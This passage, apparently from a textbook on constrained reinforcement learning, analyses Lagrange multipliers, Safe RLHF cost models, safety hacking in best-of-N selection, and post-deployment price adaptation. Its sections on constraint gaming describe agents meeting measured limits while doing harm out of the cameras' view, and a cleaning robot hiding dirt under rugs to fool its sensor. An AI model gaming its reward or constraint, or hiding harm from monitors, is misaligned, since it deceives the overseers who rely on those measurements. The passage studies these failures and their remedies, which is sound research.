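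If λ is a payment, damping its oscillations conflicts with keeping the agent's incentives honest. Under dual ascent with a step of 1, the price is 0.5 lower after a slow trip than after a medium one. With K_P at 4, the difference is 2.5, so a robot that plans ahead has five times as much influence over its next price. Dai and colleagues reduce this influence by freezing the price for a block of rounds, but the price then responds late, which causes overshoot. The conflict matters only for agents that can anticipate the price. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such agents, so designers who use it can choose the gains for stability alone.

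A designer who cares only about keeping the deployed policy within budget can accept any of these corrections, because λ doesn't have to measure anything. The designer can often check the policy's cost directly. For example, the gradually adjusting robot passes through the even mixture twice in every cycle, so a designer who saves policies throughout the last cycle and measures the cost of each could deploy one from those moments, even though λ never settles.

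## What happens when the measured cost is not the harm

A designer who checks a policy's cost before deploying it learns only what the cost signal records. If street cameras count the delivery robot's near misses, the robot can meet its budget by having fewer of them or by having them out of the cameras' view. The second is an example of constraint gaming, which means satisfying the measured limit while still causing the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

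Gaming the reward differs from gaming the constraint because the agent earns a high measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. A delivery robot games its reward if it throws parcels into a hedge and logs them as delivered. If it instead delivers every parcel but frightens pedestrians outside the cameras' view, its measured reward is accurate, so a better reward signal would not help. The agent always gains by inflating its reward, whereas hiding a unit of cost gains it λ, which is zero when the limit doesn't bind. Bunching trips to lower the next value of λ isn't constraint gaming either, since the cameras still count every near miss.

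### A route the cameras miss

Suppose the robot with three routes gains a fourth through a newly opened covered arcade. The new route yields nearly as much reward as the fast route and is just as dangerous, but it has no cameras.

| Route | Reward | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Arcade | 9.5 | 0 | 1 |

With a budget of 0.5 and no arcade, the robot always takes the medium route, and any λ from 2 to 6 is optimal. Once the arcade opens, the best policy within the measured budget splits trips evenly between the arcade and the fast route. The reward rises from 9 to 9.75 and the measured cost stays at 0.5, but the true cost doubles from 0.5 to 1. The multiplier falls to 0.5, the value at which the arcade and the fast route both score 9.5.

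That 0.5 is the reward the robot gives up (10 minus 9.5) when it moves a near miss out of the cameras' view. It is still a correct shadow price for the measured budget, but it no longer measures the reward given up to prevent a near miss.

If the arcade had no pedestrians, its true cost would be 0, but the reward, the measured cost and the multiplier would all be unchanged. A low multiplier can therefore mean either that safety requires giving up little reward or that the measured cost misses the harm, and the training log doesn't show which.

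Changing λ doesn't help, because the robot takes the fast route when λ is below 0.5 and the arcade when it is above 0.5, and the true cost is 1 either way. Even if a designer knows that each near miss does 4 units of harm and sets λ to 4, the robot takes the arcade. After subtracting the harm, the arcade is worth 5.5 and the medium route is worth 7.

A tighter budget can even increase the harm. Suppose the arcade is slower than expected and earns only 7:

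| Budget | Best policy | λ* | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always medium | 2 to 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Half medium, half arcade | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0 | Always arcade | 4 or more | 1 |

At the loosest of these budgets, hiding near misses loses the agent too much reward to be worthwhile. Tightening the budget raises λ until hiding them becomes worthwhile, and a budget of zero causes the most harm.

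### Taxing reported emissions

A regulator who taxes the emissions that factories report faces the same difficulty. Suppose a factory can clean up a ton of smoke for $20, or hide it for $3 by venting it at night. At a tax of $2 per ton, the factory reports every ton and pays. Once the tax passes $3, hiding the smoke is cheapest, and reported emissions drop sharply. If the regulator was raising the tax until reported emissions met a standard, they would stop there and might conclude that cleaning up smoke costs about $3 per ton.

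Baumol and Oates's scheme has a safeguard against this. It taxes emissions but sets its standard for air quality. If factories hide their smoke, the air stays dirty and the regulator keeps raising the tax. The higher tax doesn't clean the air, since hiding a ton still costs only 3, but the regulator can tell that something is wrong because raising the tax has no effect.

Ordinary dual ascent gives no such warning, because it uses the same cost signal to set the penalty and to determine when λ has risen far enough. A designer could restore the warning by penalising the measured cost but updating λ from an independent measure of harm. With the arcade open, λ would rise indefinitely, because no value of λ brings the true cost down to 0.5. The designer would learn that either the cost signal was faulty or no policy could meet the limit.

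### Safe RLHF

A language model's harmful replies are harder to count than near misses, so researchers usually train another model to estimate the harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because a single ranking would mix the two. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Annotators also labelled each reply safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise.

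The method trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. Both rely on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. For two replies with cost scores c₁ and c₂, the probability that annotators rank the first as more harmful is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(c₁ − c₂)))

Only the difference between the scores matters here, so comparisons alone can't determine where "unsafe" begins. The safe and unsafe labels set that boundary at zero by pushing the scores of unsafe replies above it and those of safe replies below it.

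Ideally, every reply would have a cost of zero or less. Dai, Pan and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin, and alternated between updating the language model and updating λ. But safe replies have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average, as Tabas and colleagues warned. This could happen even with a perfect cost model.

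The update to λ depends only on the cost model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, keeps a moving average of the cost model's scores and raises or lowers the logarithm of λ accordingly. If the cost model gives a harmful style of reply a low score, the harm does not raise λ.

The original experiments, now mainly of historical interest, put a small chat model, Alpaca-7B, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies, and added those prompts to the training set. Human evaluators judged the trained model more helpful and less harmful, and adjusting the multiplier during training balanced the two aims better than combining the scores with fixed weights.

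Human evaluation matters here because it doesn't depend on the cost model. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a related dataset of human judgements, cites a fall in the cost model's scores as evidence that training made replies less harmful. That is much weaker evidence, because training can lower a measured cost without reducing the harm. The robot's measured cost falls from 1 to 0.5 once training penalises it, while its true cost stays at 1.

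### Errors in the cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) identified two faults in the Safe RLHF cost model. The first is that comparisons between replies can outweigh the safety labels and push a safe reply's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe. When annotators compare two harmless replies, training raises the cost of the slightly less safe one. Five replies to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of replies.

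The other fault is sensitivity to keywords. A user writing a novel asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the reply was to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this reply at 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also scored a refusal at 0.70, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". Pandit and colleagues warn that a harmful reply can likewise get a low score if it avoids the usual keywords.

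Their replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 examples that people had labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. To test it, they ran both cost models on replies that a Safe RLHF model gave to 1,000 prompts, and asked experts to check the replies that each cost model passed:

| Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
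| Replacement | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The original cost model mostly erred by raising false alarms. Experts confirmed that at least 714 of the replies were safe, but the model passed only 86 safe ones. This is the reverse of the arcade example, because the agent is penalised for harm it hasn't done and becomes less helpful to avoid innocent words. The replacement removes most of the false alarms, but its "safe" verdicts are no more reliable, since about 9% of them were wrong for both models. Because the replacement passed so many more replies overall, it also passed nine times as many unsafe ones, which would give an agent more unpenalised harm to exploit.

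Pandit and colleagues also replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

J_r − λ · max(0, J_c − d)

This penalty is a sanction in Cooter's sense. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the expected cost at most ε above the limit, because a larger excess would lose the agent more in penalties than it could gain in reward. With rewards up to 10, a weight of 100 limits the excess to 0.1. In practice, a moderate weight was chosen by experiment, without using R_max.

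The guarantee covers only the learned cost. With the arcade open and a budget of 0.5, any weight above 0.5 makes the robot split its trips between the arcade and the fast route, exactly as the multiplier did. The method may make training steadier, but it can't correct a cost that mismeasures the harm.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model's replies had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, although the abstract gives about 60% for both. The gap was larger on 120 prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, where their model gave 106 safe replies and Safe RLHF gave 22. The human comparisons are better evidence, because the replacement cost model, which their model had trained against, scored the second test.

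### Training directly on preferences

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid training a separate cost model. Their starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on pairs of ranked replies. DPO uses the fact that the best policy for a reward r, with a penalty of weight β for leaving the reference model, satisfies:

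r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x

The language model's own probabilities therefore give the reward, and the last term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. The method first trains a model with DPO on helpfulness comparisons. It then trains a second on harmlessness comparisons, using the first model's probabilities in place of a reward model and λ to weight the cost. This method trains two models instead of Safe RLHF's three, which saves a lot of memory.

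In theory, the method has the same safeguard as Baumol and Oates's regulator. To update λ, it samples fresh replies, and several people judge whether each one is safe. If three quarters of them judge a reply unsafe, its estimated cost is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Older comparisons shape the policy, but λ depends on people's current judgements, so a harmful style of reply that the comparisons missed could still raise it.

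This is expensive, so Du and colleagues didn't do it in their experiments. One version of their method keeps λ fixed at a value from 1 to 4. The other updates λ with a cost model that the Safe RLHF team had released, and they scored the main results with a cost model from the same family. On that measure, the method beat its competitors on a set of questions about common falsehoods but trailed the final Safe RLHF model on a set of safety prompts. The results show that the cheaper method can compete on the learned cost, but they are weak evidence about harm that the learned cost misses.

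Other successors change the form of the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that replaces the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs, and another, SafeDPO, that turns the problem into supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model is generating an answer.

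### Safety hacking

An error that looks negligible on average can matter a lot once a system searches for high rewards. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto study this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), using a system that samples N replies, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining reply with the highest learned reward. They define safety hacking as returning a reply that passes the filter but violates the true safety criterion.

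The failure can be separated into contamination and amplification. Contamination is the unsafe replies that the filter lets through. Amplification is the extra chance of selecting those replies because the reward model ranks them highly. Choosing at random among the replies that pass the filter would involve contamination but no amplification.

Suppose 1% of sampled replies are unsafe, pass the filter and also have a higher learned reward than any safe reply that passes. If even one of them appears in the sample, the system returns an unsafe reply. The chance of this is at least:

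1 − 0.99^N

That gives 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. The 1% assumption is demanding, because most unsafe replies that pass a filter won't outscore every safe one. But if the replies that a better filter misses do outscore every safe one, the filter only increases the number of samples needed for the problem to appear. If such replies make up one in 10,000, drawing 30,000 samples still leads to one being selected about 95% of the time. Wachi and colleagues prove that hacking can become nearly certain as N grows, even when the average errors of both learned models are arbitrarily small.

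Their experiments with language models show a much smaller effect. They took 714 test prompts that ask for harmful content, and sampled 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the replies, and the reward model from Safe RLHF ranked the rest. A separate classifier stood in for the true safety criterion, so its own errors affect these figures:

| | Safe RLHF's reward model | Skywork reward model |
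|---|---|---|
| Unsafe selections from 1 sample | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe selections from 256 samples | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Only unsafe replies passed (256 samples) | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe reply outscored the safe ones (256 samples) | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Both columns used the same replies and the same filter, so the difference comes entirely from how the reward models ranked the replies that passed. With a reward model that tends to prefer safe replies, more search made the system safer. That result applies only to the sample sizes tested, because a larger sample could still include a rare unsafe reply with a very high score.

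As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues limit how far selection can concentrate on a few high-scoring replies. The system samples from the replies that pass, with weights that favour high rewards only up to a point. This gives a bound on safety hacking that doesn't grow with N. If κ is the unsafe share of what passes and C measures the concentration (C = 1 for random choice), the chance of an unsafe selection is at most:

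κ + √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

For κ = 0.01 and C = 2, this is about 11%, so even mild concentration permits far more than the original 1%. The remedy also doesn't show which replies the filter passed by mistake. With the Skywork reward model, it selected unsafe replies more often than the ordinary method did, 8.7% of the time compared with 6.8%.

This study used a hard filter and a fixed language model, with no multiplier or training, so we can infer little about constrained reinforcement learning from its percentages. But its distinction between contamination and amplification still applies. The arcade contaminates the set of routes with no measured cost, and the robot chooses it over the slow route because it earns 9.5 instead of 6. The average accuracy of a cost model is therefore a poor guide to what an agent trained against it will do, because training favours the errors that come with high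 rewards.

A multiplier may add to the problem because a penalty of λc further favours the replies whose cost the model underestimates most, whereas a filter treats all passing replies alike. However, language-model training usually penalises departures from a reference model, which limits concentration much as the remedy does. That penalty uses a different measure of distance, so the bound doesn't transfer directly. Wachi and colleagues suspect that systems that repeatedly steer towards high scores could amplify filter errors more than independent sampling does, but they don't test this.

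### A constraint against gaming the reward

A cost signal can also make up for a faulty reward. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot gets a reward for each square that doesn't look dirty to a cheap sensor. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor reads the square as clean either way.

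The robot trained only on the sensor's reward finished with a sensor score of 23 out of 24 and delivered no dirt. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each patch covered, and another for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end, with a fixed multiplier of 2. Covering a patch still earned 1 from the sensor but now lost 2, a net loss of 1. The robot trained with these costs also scored 23, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches.

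The cost works well here because it measures exactly what the sensor gets wrong. Every patch that the robot removes from the sensor's view ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot's possession, so:

sensor gain = patches delivered + total cost

The constrained robot's gain of 3, two deliveries and cost of 1 are consistent with each other. Since it used no rugs, that cost must be a patch it picked up and never delivered, although the paper describes its policy as never abandoning patches. For the unconstrained robot, the paper gives a gain of 2, but the final score of 23 implies a gain of 3.

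Besides the added penalty, the constrained robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of cleaning without gaming the reward. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the unconstrained one. The experiment uses a single layout and doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, so it shows that a constraint can help reduce reward gaming, but not that it is enough on its own.

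Osei also wrote the cost after working out how the robot could cheat. If the robot could push dirt under the bin as well, it would collect the reward while the cost stayed at zero, gaming both the reward and the constraint.

### Conservative estimates

One way to handle an unreliable cost signal is to assume that the true cost is higher than the estimate. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, do this in two stages. They first train a language model to keep a deliberately pessimistic cost estimate, the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, within a limit. They then score the trained model's replies to prompts it hasn't seen, and release it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found".

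Suppose the limit is zero and the test replies have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. With 400 replies, the 95% upper bound is about −0.02, which is below the limit, so the model passes. With 100 replies, the bound is about 0.07, so it fails. This test protects against a model that looks safe because of a lucky sample. Chittepu and colleagues report that three small language models trained this way were safe with high probability.

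But both stages use the same learned cost model, so the confidence bound covers sampling error but not measurement error. A robot that always takes the arcade has a measured cost of 0 on every trip. Its upper bound is therefore also 0, however few trips the designer tests, and it passes a zero limit at any confidence level.

The method also drops the safety labels from the cost model's training and relies on comparisons alone. Since comparisons determine only differences between scores, adding 1 to every score would fit the data equally well. The designer therefore needs other evidence to decide which average score counts as safe.

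A conservative cost estimate would help with the arcade only if it were higher where the measurement is poor. If the designer assumed a cost of 1 on any route without cameras, the robot would return to the medium route. But it would also avoid an empty arcade, which would have been the best route.

### Learning the constraint from people

When nobody can write down an adequate cost signal, the designer can try to infer one from people's judgements of whole episodes. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, show that an inferred cost can rank episodes correctly and still be too low on average. Costs often have a heavy tail because one mistake leads to others. For example, a robot that hits an obstacle is more likely to be in danger for some time afterwards. Bradley-Terry models tend to produce a more symmetric distribution, which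 underestimates the average cost.

Suppose 90 of 100 trips have a true cost of 0, nine have a cost of 1 and one has a cost of 41, so the average is 0.5. A learned model that scores these three groups 0, 1 and 2 ranks the trips correctly, but its average is only 0.11. With a budget of 0.25, the robot appears to be well within its limit, although its true average cost is twice the budget.

Their remedy adds a "dead zone" above the safety threshold. Ordinary training pushes the score of an unsafe episode above zero, whereas this method pushes it above a positive number δ. They prove that the resulting distribution has a heavier upper tail. They don't prove that the tail is the right size. Its size depends on δ, and the labels don't show whether the worst trip cost 41 or 4. The method also gathers new labels while the agent trains, so people can judge behaviour that wasn't in the original data.

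New labels help with the arcade only if annotators can see inside it. If they judge trips from the street cameras' footage, they will label the arcade safe, and the learned constraint will repeat the original error.

### Audits

Suppose inspectors audit a random tenth of the arcade trips and add any near misses they see to the camera count. The arcade's measured cost rises only from 0 to 0.1. With a budget of 0.5, the robot still divides its trips between the arcade and the fast route, and its true cost is still 1. The medium route becomes best again only if the inspectors audit more than about 58% of arcade trips.

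The designer can correct for rare audits by scaling up the count of near misses. If the inspectors watch a tenth of the trips, each near miss they find counts as ten. The arcade's average measured cost is then 1, its true value, and the robot goes back to the medium route.

But the correction makes the measurement noisier. Over 100 arcade trips, the measured average has a standard error of 0.3, more than half the budget of 0.5, so λ would jump around unless the designer used longer rounds or a smaller step size. The audit also has to be unpredictable. If the robot could tell which trips the inspectors were watching, it could take more care on those alone. The inspectors would then count no near misses, and multiplying their count by ten would still give zero.

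## Whether the price still acts after training

In the usual method, the multiplier λ shapes the policy's parameters during training, and the training program then discards it. The deployed robot follows the learned policy and receives no penalty for a near miss. Cameras and audits therefore can't correct the robot, because its behaviour no longer depends on what they record.

The budget also holds only on average over the training conditions. Suppose 80% of training days were dry, with an average cost of 0.4 per trip, and 20% were icy, with an average cost of 0.9. The overall average was 0.5, exactly the budget. In a city where half the days are icy, the same policy has an average cost of 0.65.

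### Three responses to a change

Suppose the robot takes the medium route on every trip, which is the best response both to a price of 4 and to a budget of 0.5. After deployment, either the fast route's reward rises from 10 to 13, or the medium route becomes twice as dangerous and its cost rises to 1.

| | Fast route earns 13 | Medium route costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Medium, cost 0.5 | Medium, cost 1 |
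| Retrained at λ = 4 | Fast, cost 1 | Slow or fast, cost 0 or 1 |
| Retrained with a budget of 0.5 | Half slow, half fast, cost 0.5, λ* = 7 | Half slow, half fast, cost 0.5, λ* = 4 |

When the fast route earns 13, it scores 9 at a price of 4, while the medium route scores 7. A robot retrained at that price switches to the fast route, and its cost doubles. If the robot is instead retrained with a cost budget of 0.5, the best policy is an even mixture of slow and fast trips, which earns 9.5, and the price has to rise to 7 to keep the cost at 0.5. The two results differ in the way Weitzman described when he compared fixing a price with fixing a quantity, but only if someone retrains the robot. The frozen policy stays within the budget and earns 0.5 less than the mixture.

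When the medium route becomes more dangerous, the frozen policy incurs twice the permitted cost, and nothing in the robot corrects it. Retraining at the old price doesn't reliably fix this, because the slow and fast routes then tie at 6. A designer who monitors the near misses can retrain with the budget, but the robot keeps exceeding it until the new policy is ready.

### Unseen patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this gap in simulated diabetes care, where an agent recommends insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, and the agent can't observe this directly. They trained agents with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, and tested them on new patients from three treatment groups and three age groups. In every family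 of algorithms, policies that had met their constraints in training often broke the safety requirements on the new patients.

The remedy in this study was a shield, a separate program that checks the policy's recommendations. It forecasts how each likely recommendation would affect the patient's blood glucose and makes the risky ones less likely. For PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, the shield increased patients' time in the healthy glucose range by 13–14%.

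The shield blocks insulin and recommends sugar if glucose falls below 60 mg/dL, but between 60 and 80 it stops using its forecasts because noise in that range made it overreact. The clinical threshold for low glucose is 70, so the original policy is in control when a patient first becomes hypoglycaemic.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends supplementing constrained training with runtime monitoring, anomaly detection and cautious fallback policies. None of these three needs a multiplier, but a few other methods keep using one after training. Those methods differ in what they must measure and how quickly they respond.

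### A policy that takes λ as an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues designed their algorithm for tasks like the monitoring problem, where no fixed price works reliably even if conditions never change. They treat λ as part of the state, so the policy's action depends on both the agent's surroundings and the current price.

During training, the program draws states and multipliers at random and trains the policy on the combined reward for each multiplier. The aim is a single network that produces the best behaviour for every multiplier. Training doesn't enforce the constraint or search for λ*.

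During execution, the network does not change, but dual ascent keeps updating λ, starting from 0. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps between updates.

The delivery robot would learn to switch from the fast route to the medium one at λ = 2, and to the slow one at λ = 6. With a budget of 0.5 and a step size of 1, four fast trips raise λ to 2. The robot then takes the medium route, which uses exactly the budget, so λ stays at 2.

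If the medium route becomes twice as dangerous, each trip adds 0.5 to λ. After eight trips λ reaches 6, and from then on the robot alternates between slow and medium trips, which brings its average cost back to the budget of 0.5. Because the network's switching points are out of date, the robot earns 7.5 per trip, although mixing slow and fast trips would now earn 8.

The robot exceeds its limit by a total of 4 over those eight trips, which is the rise in λ divided by the step size. A step size of 4 would cut the delay to two trips and the excess to 1, but a larger step weakens the guarantee on reward.

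Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the agent's actual long-run average meets every requirement. Its expected average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size and B is the largest gap between a single step's measurement and its requirement. The proof assumes that:

- some policy meets every requirement with room to spare;
- the trained network really does choose the best behaviour at each λ;
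- the measurements between updates are unbiased estimates of how the current policy performs.

The guarantee is for the whole sequence of actions, so it no longer applies if the designer stops updating λ and keeps the current policy. It also does not limit the cost of any particular eight trips.

In the main experiment, an agent moves around a square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, the agent ran 100 times for 200,000 steps each, with the multipliers updated at every step. All 100 runs met all four requirements, usually exceeding them. The requirements that were harder to meet had higher multipliers. The agent ran in the environment it had trained in, so the experiment tests whether the multipliers can steer a fixed network, but not how well they do so when the environment changes.

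They also show why λ should be an input. In the monitoring problem, the best behaviour changes when a multiplier passes 1. The policy with λ as an input switched immediately, while an ordinary primal-dual method, which has to relearn its behaviour, took about 8,000 more rounds of ten steps each. During that delay, both the multiplier and the shortfall in time spent in the neglected region kept growing. The two runs used very different step sizes, so the cause of the delay is more informative than its length.

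The price λ changes in operation, but this training gives the agent no reason to manipulate it by bunching slow trips, because during training λ doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

The algorithm needs a working cost signal after deployment. Suppose the medium route is as safe as it was in training, but its cameras fail and record no near misses. λ drops to 1.5 after a medium trip, so the robot takes the fast route, which raises λ back to 2. The robot keeps alternating between the two routes. The recorded cost averages 0.5, but the true cost averages 0.75. In this case, updating λ after deployment makes the robot more dangerous than a frozen policy, which would have stayed on the medium route at a true cost of 0.5.

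### A price for poor phone service

*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated mobile phone network. One program saves energy by switching off cells, the areas that individual transmitters serve. Another moves users between the remaining cells to balance the load. The cost is the share of users who have no coverage or receive too little of the data they need.

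Their earlier system discarded its multiplier after training, so in light traffic the frozen policy left much of its allowance for poor service unused and saved less energy than it could have. The operator also had to train a new policy for each service target, and replacing the load-balancing program could push poor service over the limit.

The new energy-saving policy takes λ as an input. The update is multiplicative:

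λ ← λ · exp(α(V − V*)/V*)

V is the measured share of poorly served users, V* is the target and α is the step size. With a target of 5% and α = 0.5, a period with 10% poor service multiplies λ by about 1.65, and one with 20% multiplies it by about 4.5. A period with no poor service lowers λ by only 39%, so the price can rise much faster than it can fall.

In the simulations, λ changes once per simulated day, so the first day of a sudden overload passes with no correction. Over N days, provided λ stays inside its permitted range, the average excess as a fraction of the target is exactly:

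ln(λ_N/λ_0) / (αN)

For example, if λ rises twentyfold over 100 days with α = 0.5, poor service averages about 6% above its target, or 5.3% of users instead of 5%.

Ko and colleagues found that one policy saved about as much energy as three policies trained separately for different targets. With light traffic, it saved about seven percentage points more than the earlier system. They also paired energy-saving programs with load-balancing programs from other training runs, and all 20 pairs kept poor service within half a percentage point of the target without retraining.

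The range of λ comes from training, so the method can fail when traffic goes well beyond the training conditions. If service is still too poor when λ reaches its maximum, λ can't rise any further to improve it. The operator can still see that λ is stuck, which suggests the policy may need retraining. For sudden overloads, Ko and colleagues suggest a separate rule that stops the program from switching off cells when total traffic passes a set level.

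Other work uses the same division between training and operation. In *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025), only the multiplier updates run once the system is operating. If many agents share a limit, they also have to agree on the price. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) has them do this by communicating in rounds, and proves that violation of the limit shrinks with more rounds, better connections, smaller steps and more flexible policies.

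### Adjusting the price between episodes

A policy that didn't have λ as an input during training can still respond to one if a separate step changes its action probabilities. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a network that adapts to a new task by reading the record of its earlier attempts. Its weights stay fixed. An extra output predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and the system then reweights the actions:

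new probability ∝ original probability × exp(−λĉ)

If two actions start out equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 0, then at λ = 1 the network picks the higher-cost action 27% of the time.

λ starts at zero and changes after each episode:

λ ← λ + λ_max · (episode cost − budget) / B_max

Here λ_max is a cap on λ, and B_max is the largest budget used for that kind of task. λ starts at zero in every new deployment and can't fall below zero. The first episode therefore carries no penalty from λ, and λ reaches its cap only after the agent has exceeded its budget by a total of B_max. The agent may have to exceed its budget again in each new deployment before λ rises.

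The size of the violation matters in this rule. By contrast, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a fixed step in one experiment, where training continues while the dangerous areas change. λ rises by 0.01 after an episode that breaks the limit and falls by 0.01 otherwise, so going from 2 to 6 takes at least 400 episodes, however serious the violations are. When λ is above zero, it also levels off only if about half of all episodes break the limit.

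Kwon, Moeini and colleagues used five simulated tasks. In DarkRoom, the agent looks for a hidden goal on a grid with 50 hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, robots have to reach a goal but can't detect hazards until they touch them. In HalfCheetah and Ant, robots run under a hidden speed limit. In the first three tasks, goals and hazards were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges during testing. The running tasks used new speed limits in testing.

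The cap was set by trying a series of fixed multipliers on the training tasks and choosing the largest one up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the reward it earned with no penalty. The cap therefore depends on how much reward the designer is willing to lose, and it may be too low to enforce the budget.

They also compared the adaptive λ with a fixed one, using the same trained network:

| Task | Cap | Fixed λ | Average cost, fixed | Average cost, adaptive | Over budget, fixed | Over budget, adaptive |
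|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 | 10.17 | 9.69 | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 10 | 0.3 | 13.29 | 11.80 | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 | 3.94 | 3.59 | 18.0% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 30 | 10 | 3.49 | 4.08 | 17.4% | 18.4% |

The adaptive multiplier gave a lower average cost than the fixed one in four of the five tasks, but this is weak evidence that feedback helps. On the training tasks, the adaptive λ peaked above the fixed value in PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, close to it in DarkRoom, and below it in Ant. The differences in cost follow the same pattern, so the size of the penalty may explain them. The study didn't test a fixed λ set to the adaptive one's average. Even with the adaptive λ, agents exceeded their budgets in 14–18% of episodes.

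For an agent that maximises r − λc exactly, a higher price never raises the cost. The agent studied here, however, only avoids actions with a high predicted immediate cost, so a robot can take several harmless steps towards a hazard and then be unable to stop in time. In PointGoal and CarGoal, raising a fixed λ sometimes increased the share of episodes over budget. Compared with no multiplier, the adaptive λ in Ant reduced that share from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the average cost from 3.54 to 4.08, because the remaining violations were larger.

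The method needs the true cost of each episode and reliable predictions for individual actions. The network learned only from actions that a teaching program had taken, so its predictions may be wrong for other actions. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with the short horizon differently, using a shield that compares the remaining budget with an estimate of all the cost still to come, so it can respond before an episode ends. That estimate also comes from training and stays fixed in operation.

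### A calibrated price on a language model's replies

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a method that applies a price, λ, each time a frozen language model answers a prompt. In the version with the best results, the model generates 20 replies, a reward model and a cost model score each one, and the system returns the reply with the highest r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost. Suppose one reply has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With no penalty, the system returns the first reply. At λ = 0.6, the scores are 1.4 and 2.2, so it returns the second.

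The designer calibrates λ once, before deployment. The experiments used 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. For any λ, the calibration reweights these replies to match the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the reference model, then computes their average cost. This average never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ at which it meets the budget. To allow for an unlucky sample of prompts, the researchers repeated the search on 10,000 resampled sets and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values.

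For a small Llama model with three billion parameters, different budgets gave the following results. The costs are scores from the learned cost model, and lower scores are safer:

| Budget | Calibrated λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | None | Not achievable |

The average cost met every budget the model could achieve. The price rose about tenfold as the budget tightened from −4.25 to −4.5, because the frozen model rarely writes replies much safer than that, and the price can only affect which of its replies are selected.

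The main comparison used a budget of −4, and separate reward and cost models scored the replies to 1,024 test prompts. The calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the language model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better.

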